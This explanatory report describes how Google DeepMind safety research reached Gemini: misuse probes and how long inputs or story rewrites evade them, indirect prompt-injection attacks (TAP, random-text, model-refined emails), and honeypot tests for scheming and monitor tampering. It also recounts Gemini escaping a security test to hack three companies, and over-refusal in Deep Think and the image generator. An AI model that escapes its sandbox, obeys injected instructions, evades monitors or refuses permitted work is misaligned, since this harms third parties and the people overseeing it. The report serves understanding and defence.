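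The finding may not hold for current Gemini models. Google DeepMind warned that future versions could differ, and Google has since released Gemini 4. If Google trained Gemini 4 with more reinforcement learning or more effective safety rewards, SFT could account for less of its behaviour than it did in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

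## Research methods tried on or built into Gemini

Google DeepMind has said that it deployed probes that look for signs of misuse in production Gemini models, which makes them a clear case of its safety research reaching production. Several other methods are not known to have done so. Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders performed worse than simpler alternatives, and Google DeepMind has not said that it uses debate, MONA or training on synthetic documents in production.

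### How a probe reads a request

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with hacking. These requests are hard for any classifier to identify because a security engineer and a criminal may ask almost the same question.

Gemini has a long list of activations for each token in a request, and recalculates the list at every layer. The researchers copied the activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, gives each token a score and averages the scores:

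score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is a list of learned weights, and w·xⱼ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If the average exceeds a threshold, Google can step in before Gemini answers. The researchers trained their probes on only 3,175 examples, some attacks and some harmless.

Gemini already computes the activations that a probe reads, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it uses less than one ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a language model to check the same request.

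### Attacks hidden in long inputs

Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, enough for several software projects. A probe that averages its scores across all those tokens can easily miss a short harmful request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the request has 20 tokens scoring 5 each, and that harmless tokens score −1. The request alone averages 5. If the user adds 100,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to about −1, and the probe doesn't flag the request.

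The linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

One fix is to use the highest-scoring token instead of an average. One probe of this kind caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. The researchers preferred a compromise, which takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the score. In the example above, the harmful request fills at least one run of ten, so the score is 5 however much code surrounds it.

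| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long harmless code | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Highest-scoring token | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Highest-scoring run of ten | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
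| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The researchers also trained an attention probe on long inputs. It missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't all fit in the chips' memory. The ten-token design needed only short training examples. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs and found another that worked about as well.

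The weighted error in the last column combines the error rates from nine sets of tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so it isn't the share of wrong answers. The heavier weight on false alarms makes sense because attacks are rare. If the preferred probe checked a million harmless short prompts and 100 attacks, it would flag about 7,000 of the harmless prompts and catch about 91 of the attacks, so almost 99% of its flags would be wrong.

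The probe also did badly on some harder tests. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, against 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, against 21% for Flash. It did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% against 8.7% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledged that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

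### Using Flash for the doubtful cases

The probe and Flash can also be combined in a cascade. The probe clears prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and Flash checks only the prompts in between. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

The paper gives the share of prompts that went to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Even checking 3% would cost more than one-fiftieth as much as checking everything, unless those prompts were shorter than average. The error bars overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The saving is much less doubtful, and it has separate support. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes spotted potentially harmful conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, with about a millionth of the computation.

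### What Google says it deployed

Kramár and colleagues wrote that their findings "have informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes" in versions of Gemini that people use, and that these probes look for cyberattacks. This is good evidence that Google uses the method, but "informed" leaves open whether the company runs the design that did best in the paper. They didn't say which products have probes, what happens when a probe flags a request, or how many attacks the probes have stopped.

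The paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgements name 15 people from a separate group, Gemini Introspection, who worked on adding probes to production models. Shah and Farquhar said in July 2026 that this was a big job because probes touch many parts of Google's systems. They credited the Frontier Safety Framework with an early start on safeguards, which they said had been particularly useful for this work. They also said their team had worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring into AI agents that the company uses internally.

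### Steering vectors

Researchers can change activations as well as read them. A **steering vector** is a fixed list of numbers that they add to a model's activations while it runs, to push it towards a trait such as truthfulness. A product team could use one to respond quickly to a new problem, without retraining the whole model.

In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja reported trying this with Gemini 1.5. They trained a vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions on which GopherCite had done poorly. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised the score by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only 4.

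Google then updated Gemini 1.5. The vector still helped about as much as before, raising the score from 75% to 92.6%. But the new version was much better at learning from examples in its prompt, and prompting now reached 95%. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred a model with written instructions instead.

Turner and Kurzeja also found that an apparent improvement on a second test came from a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. They ended the project and called the result "largely negative", but still thought steering might be useful if a system applied it only when needed. Their work shows that a method can easily look ready for production because the model it is tested on has a temporary weakness.

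### Sparse autoencoders

DeepMind put much more effort into **sparse autoencoders**. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can name, such as violence or French text. In 2024, Shah and colleagues wrote that their interpretability work had recently focused on sparse autoencoders. By then, the team had released a full set for two sizes of Gemma 2, one of Google's openly available models.

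The next year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these features could help detect harmful requests. They expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful features to work well on new kinds of jailbreak, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They compared it with an ordinary linear probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

The linear probe performed best. Its AUC was 0.999 even on unfamiliar data, so it almost always rated a harmful request as riskier than a harmless one. A classifier using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even its training examples. A classifier using about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks. The autoencoders seemed to lose some of the information that the probe used.

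Sparse autoencoders were useful for finding mistakes in the data. One feature separated harmful from harmless examples very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers fixed the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler tools could catch similar problems.

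Smith and colleagues deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders, though they didn't rule out using them. They also noted how well the linear probe had worked, though it needed little compute, and expected that developers could use such probes for monitoring immediately. Several of them, including Arthur Conmy, János Kramár and Neel Nanda, then worked on the Gemini probes. The near-perfect score on Gemma did not carry over to production, where a linear probe missed nearly every attack in long inputs.

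### Debate and MONA

Debate is meant for questions too hard for a judge to answer alone. Two models argue, and researchers hope that exposing a lie will be easier than defending one.

In 2024, Shah and colleagues summarised discouraging results from experiments on debate. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, judges who heard a debate did much worse than judges who had the information themselves, although theory suggested that the two should be close. The experiments gave only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges more accurate. The team thought the arguments were good but the judges were weak, so it planned to train better judges.

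A dishonest debater can also break an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent can't find the flaw. The team has since made theoretical progress on this problem by publishing a version of debate in which the opponent gives a probability for each claim instead of choosing one to attack. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is wrong, and its own confusing argument makes that difficult. Shah and Farquhar wrote in 2026 that most of their recent experiments on debate were unpublished, and did not report any use of debate in Gemini's training.

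**MONA** (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) deals with cheating that takes several steps. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards it for the final result, it can learn to write easy tests that a bad program will pass. With MONA, the reward for each step depends on how promising an overseer thinks the step is, and not on later success. Writing easy tests therefore earns no extra reward when the program passes them, even if the overseer wouldn't have spotted the trick.

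An agent trained with MONA can still learn long plans if the overseer can see why each step is useful. It would probably miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, which is a drawback if the goal is to train systems more capable than people. Shah and Farquhar described MONA as research and didn't mention any production use.

### Training on synthetic documents

Google DeepMind found that deleting bad examples from Gemini's SFT data often failed to remove an unwanted behavior. Its paper *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes an attempt to add good examples instead. The researchers wrote a document listing the traits they wanted and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to help turn it into two kinds of training material for Gemini 3 Flash.

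The first kind consisted of invented blog posts, emails, research papers and Reddit threads about a world in which Gemini already had these traits. Flash learned from them during **midtraining**, an extra stage between pretraining and SFT. The second kind consisted of conversations in which Pro, with the relevant trait in its instructions, answered difficult requests for advice. The researchers then removed the instructions so that Flash would learn to show the trait without being told to.

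They tested Flash in situations unlike the training examples:

- playing a therapist whose client keeps trying to get it to endorse a delusion
- working as an agent under pressure to break rules to reach a target
- working as an agent whose goals or independence are under threat, with a chance to leak information
- talking to an auditing model that has five turns to push it into violating one of the traits

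The conversations improved results on all four tests, some mildly and some significantly. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the conversations. Flash's coding and general chat ability stayed about the same.

In one early attempt, the researchers trained Flash to ask for clarification when a request was vague, but it began asking for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" Although each training example was reasonable, together they taught Flash to always ask. The researchers built a tool to find such overused patterns before training.

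Midtraining caused more trouble, giving no useful results for many weeks and often damaging Flash's other abilities. Some early models could list the desired traits when asked but didn't reliably act on them. This is a good reason to test what a model does under pressure as well as asking it about its values.

Google DeepMind presented this as an informal research update and did not say that any production model uses the method. The researchers started from versions of Flash that hadn't been through reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether the new traits would last through the rest of Gemini's training. Shah and Farquhar listed the study under Deep Alignment, which suggests only that the researchers hope to use the method in production.

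### The Frontier Safety Framework and launches

The Frontier Safety Framework has mostly changed how Google decides whether to launch a model. In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) proposed to define the abilities that would make a model severely dangerous, test models for them regularly, and apply a plan if a model came close to having them. Some readers objected that the framework contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed and said the science was too young for commitments.

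Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires Google to assess a new frontier model before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. If the model has reached a dangerous level of ability, Google may release it only after judging that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

Google can take competitors into account in that judgement. If other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. This is a sensible way to describe the added risk, but it allows careless competitors to lower Google's standard.

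The framework can affect training too, because it includes safety fine-tuning among the possible safeguards. Its main effect, though, is to make Google run certain tests and reach a formal decision. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two cases:

- **Weapons:** Google at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the dangerous level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It later concluded that the model had not.
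- **Hacking:** Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges but none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. This met the warning threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to reach. Google decided that the model was still below the dangerous level, released it and kept its safeguards against hacking.

The hacking case supports Shah and Farquhar's view that the framework helped get probes into production, since the probes address the same risk. Neither case describes Google cancelling a launch. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

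### Why probes got in

Probes gave Google a check on each request that was nearly as accurate as a language model's and used almost no compute, which it couldn't easily get another way. When researchers compared steering vectors and sparse autoencoders with good alternatives, they found no such advantage. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni's team likewise reported that early improvements from sparse autoencoders looked promising but kept disappearing when the team tried hard to find a strong, simple method to compare them with.

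Debate and MONA are harder to judge this way because they are mainly meant for systems whose work people can't check. They may prove important, but Gemini's developers have less reason to adopt them while people can still judge most of a chatbot's replies.

Ease of installation doesn't explain the difference. Probes required several teams to change their systems, which Shah had warned makes developers less likely to adopt a method. Synthetic training data would probably be easier to add. But it helped probes that tests had already indicated hacking was a growing risk, that work on safeguards had started early, and that a group of engineers was available to install them. Synthetic-document training may also be too new.

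These explanations rest on one clear success and a handful of other cases, all of which Google allowed its researchers to publish. Shah and Farquhar said that most of their team's work on safeguards is unpublished. A company has an obvious reason to announce a success, but it may also withhold a safeguard that works because attackers could study the description. Publishing a failure, such as steering vectors, reveals much less to attackers. We therefore can't tell from the published cases what share of DeepMind's methods reach Gemini, or whether these cases make that share look too high or too low.

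## How released Gemini models have behaved

Google publishes safety scores for most new Gemini models. The main scores only show whether a model did better or worse than an earlier one. They suggest that Google has found it hard to reduce harmful replies and needless refusals at the same time. The best-known Gemini failure, that of its image generator in February 2024, involved a similar difficulty.

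### Safer, then more helpful

In its Gemini 2.5 report, Google compared the 2.0 and 2.5 models with Gemini 1.5 on automated tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 12.7% lower than 1.5 Flash for content policy violations in English, which is an improvement, but also 13.2% lower for helpfulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.6% higher than 1.5 Flash for helpfulness and kept about two-thirds of 2.0 Flash's improvement on policy violations. Its tone, meaning how objective and respectful it was, improved by 7.9%.

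Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, violations on requests that included an image were 5.2% higher for 2.0 Flash and 6.4% higher for 2.5 Flash.

Google compared 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash in spring 2025. The newer model scored 4.1% lower on text safety and 9.6% lower on safety for requests with images, according to Briefly's *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety*, a summary of a TechCrunch article.

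Google attributes such declines to newer models answering borderline requests that older ones would have refused, with automated graders marking some of those answers as violations. Google's reviewers read the flagged replies from the 2.5 models and concluded that nearly all were either false alarms or "not egregious", and that they came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. Google's explanation is plausible because helpfulness rose at the same time. But the "not egregious" replies were still violations, and Google didn't report how many there were.

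### Percentages of what?

Google didn't specify in the 2.5 report whether these changes were relative or in percentage points. Even if they were relative, readers couldn't tell from them how often the model breaks the rules. A relative drop of 10% could take the rate from 20% to 18%, or from 1% to 0.9%.

Google's later wording suggests that the changes are in percentage points. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the changes as "absolute", and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, also from Google DeepMind, labels them as percentage points.

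Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer on hard problems, scored 16.3 percentage points lower than 2.5 Pro for text violations. If the score is the share of replies with a violation, 2.5 Pro must have broken a policy in at least 16.3% of its replies on that test, because a rate can't fall below zero. Everyday users probably saw far fewer violations, since developers fill such tests with requests likely to cause trouble.

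Google also wrote that 2.5 Pro's overall violation rates were "low" in its assurance evaluations, which staff outside the development team run. Both results could be right if the assurance prompts were easier, but Google didn't publish either rate.

Deep Think's caution made it less helpful. It scored 9.9 points lower than 2.5 Pro at following instructions, and Google DeepMind listed occasional refusals of harmless requests as the model's main content-safety limitation.

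Adding up changes from several reports is risky, as the results for 2.5 Flash show. If the June 2025 figures are percentage points, 2.5 Flash was 4.5 points worse than 2.0 Flash on text, close to the 4.1 reported in spring. But on images, the June figures imply a gap of 1.2 points, compared with 9.6 in spring. Google had changed its text tests by June but did not report changing the image test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025) records that Google moved the model from preview to general availability in the meantime, so the model itself may have changed.

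### Newer Flash models

Later Flash models mostly improved. The table shows the changes reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, and in the model card for 3.6 Flash. A minus sign means fewer violations.

| New model | Compared with | Text violations | Violations across several languages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 |
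| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 |

Gemini 3 Flash also scored 10.4 points lower for unjustified refusals, so Google seems to have improved both safety and helpfulness in that model.

Google's summaries can be more favorable than its results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that 3.1 Pro "outperforms" 3 Pro on safety and tone, although it was 0.1 points worse on text safety. A difference that small probably means nothing, but it also doesn't support a claim of better text safety.

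### Failure rates under attack

Google published failure rates for its automated red teaming, in which copies of Gemini generate prompts meant to elicit bad replies. The prompts elicited dangerous content from Gemini 1.5 Pro in 43.5% of cases and from 2.5 Pro in 24.3%. On the ordinary English test, 2.5 Pro's violations were only 0.9% lower than 1.5 Pro's.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The attackers' figure covers only dangerous content, such as instructions for causing harm, while the ordinary test covers all the policies, including those on hateful and sexual material. Gemini could have become much better at withholding dangerous instructions while becoming more willing to write offensive fiction.

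The two kinds of test gave conflicting results on the helpfulness of 2.0 Flash. It was clearly less helpful than 1.5 Flash in the ordinary test, but attackers found unhelpful replies from it slightly less often (8.1%, against 9.5% for 1.5 Flash). In both kinds of test, 2.5 Flash did better than the two older models, which fits Google's statement that it worked on over-refusal for that generation.

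Google also tested **indirect prompt injection**, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a user asks the model to read. In the test, the attacker emailed the user, who asked Gemini to summarize the email. The attack succeeded if Gemini obeyed the hidden instructions and sent the attacker private information from the user's earlier conversations, in this case a fictitious passport number.

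Programs wrote the malicious emails in three ways. One asked another model to keep improving the message, using Gemini's estimated chance of falling for it as a guide. The next added random text to a plain request and kept whatever raised that chance. The third method, called TAP, used natural language such as role-play and saw only Gemini's replies. These are the success rates of the best email from each method, across 500 test conversations:

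| Method of attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Improved by another model | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Random text added | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

Google credited the improvement in the 2.5 models to the adversarial training added for that generation. This is unusually good evidence that research affected a released model, because Google named the method, the models and the behaviour the method was meant to change. However, much else changed between 2.0 and 2.5, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

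An attacker using the most effective email of the first type could still expect to succeed against 2.5 Pro in about three out of five conversations. Google wrote that 2.5 Pro was less resilient than 2.5 Flash and suggested that its greater capability was limiting the defences. Pro was less resilient against two of the attack methods, but it resisted TAP better than Flash did.

### The image generator

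In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its chatbot. Users soon found that it drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) described pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. On 22 February, Google stopped the chatbot from generating any images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong' following widely panned image generator*.

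The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's senior vice president for search and advertising, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He said the feature had launched three weeks earlier and had clearly "missed the mark".

Raghavan described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so it produced wrong pictures. The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused some requests that weren't offensive, as Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reported.

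Google's aims were reasonable. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor hasn't specified a sex or race, and a generator that always draws the same sort of person will reinforce a stereotype. But when someone asks for a German soldier in 1943, the historical setting limits who the picture can accurately show, even if the user doesn't say so. Google's tuning apparently made the model vary sex and race in both cases.

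A test that measured only variety would have missed this problem. Suppose Google had asked for 100 pictures of doctors, teachers and chief executives, and scored the generator on how many kinds of people appeared. A generator that varied the people in every picture regardless of context would have received the top score. Google would also have needed to include requests for which variety was wrong, and to count refusals separately.

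### Model, instructions or review?

The chatbot passed requests to Imagen 2, a separate image model, so the mistake could have come from either system. Google might have trained Imagen to vary the people it drew, or told the chatbot to add descriptions of different people to users' requests. Raghavan's word "tuned" fits both explanations. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024) used the more specific term "fine-tuned", which would normally mean training. Raghavan also said the chatbot was separate from Google's underlying AI models, which suggests that the fault wasn't in Gemini's pretraining.

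The refusals may have had a different cause from the inaccurate pictures, since a chatbot can decline a request before the image model receives it, and a filter can block a finished picture. So Google's account shows at most that its tuning choices caused the problem, not whether those choices were in a model's weights or in written instructions.

The review also failed, since ordinary users found the mistakes within three weeks without any special skill. Pichai told staff in a note that the results were "completely unacceptable". According to Michigan Public, he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, stronger evaluations and red teaming, and technical recommendations. The promise to change the launch process suggests that Google thought the problem went beyond a badly worded instruction.

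Later that year, Google moved its Responsible AI teams and the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind. These moves fit the promise of structural changes, though Google may have wanted them anyway. Because the app team was still outside the laboratory when the image generator failed, the episode is stronger evidence about Google's product decisions than about whether DeepMind's safety methods worked.

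In 2025, Google's tests found a milder kind of uneven caution. When given a photograph of a person, Gemini 2.5 models sometimes drew conclusions that the picture didn't support. Google reported that they did this more often for people with lighter skin than darker skin, although they should have declined in both cases. This was a different task from drawing people and may have had a different cause.

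### Three companies' systems

In May 2026, Gemini models broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Irregular, an outside firm, was testing the models' hacking skills in an exercise that should have confined them to practice targets, but the models got onto the open internet. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini apparently didn't take any information from the companies.

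The public learned about the break-ins in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them and Google confirmed the details. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised Google for keeping quiet for months. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the few leading AI developers that hadn't.

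Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributed the incident to a mistake in how Google's testing partner had configured the test. That mistake explains how Gemini could reach the companies, but not why it attacked them. Perhaps nothing Gemini saw distinguished the real servers from practice ones, in which case a careful human tester might have attacked them too. If there were signs that the servers were real, Gemini either missed them or carried on despite them, and either would be a fault in the model.

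Training Gemini to refuse hacking requests wouldn't have prevented the break-ins. The testers wanted Gemini to hack, so a refusal would have ruined the exercise. Gemini needed to recognise where its permission ended, which is a different skill from recognising a harmful request. The probes Google uses to catch cyberattacks also target misuse by customers, and a firm measuring a model's hacking ability has good reason to have them switched off. The break-ins are therefore poor evidence of how well the probes work.

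### From behaviour back to research

Even a well-documented behaviour usually has several possible explanations. For example, Gemini 2.5 refused fewer harmless requests than 2.0, and Google described two changes that could have caused this: new examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a Critic that graded replies during reinforcement learning. A more capable model might also have understood the requests better. All three explanations would produce similar scores, and even knowing which was right wouldn't show whether Google's developers got an idea from Sparrow, a competitor's paper or users' complaints.

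Researchers who can retrain a model can narrow down the causes of its behavior. For example, Google DeepMind's retraining experiments linked the distress Gemini expresses after repeated criticism partly to the prompts used in its fine-tuning. Recording the same outbursts through the chatbot, even for months, might not have revealed this link.

Good behaviour in a test is also harder to interpret if the model recognises the test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Google DeepMind paper, warns that models are getting better at this, so the researchers built **honeypots**, situations that give a model a realistic chance to misbehave. Gemini worked on coding tasks in the laboratory's real alignment research code, where it might, for example, have been able to tamper with a system that monitors its reasoning. The researchers didn't plant any weaknesses in the code, because an artificial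 one could have revealed that this was a test.

A honeypot can show what Gemini does when it has an opportunity to misbehave but, like a safety score, it can't show whether safety research caused that behavior. A model that leaves the monitor alone might have learned to do so from safety training, or might never have been inclined to interfere.

Google has since begun to report on this kind of behaviour for a released model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of cheating and overreach, and a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them. The Gemini 2.5 report covered stealth and awareness of being tested mainly as abilities that might become dangerous. The newer report also covers what the model tends to do, which is more relevant to what went wrong in May.
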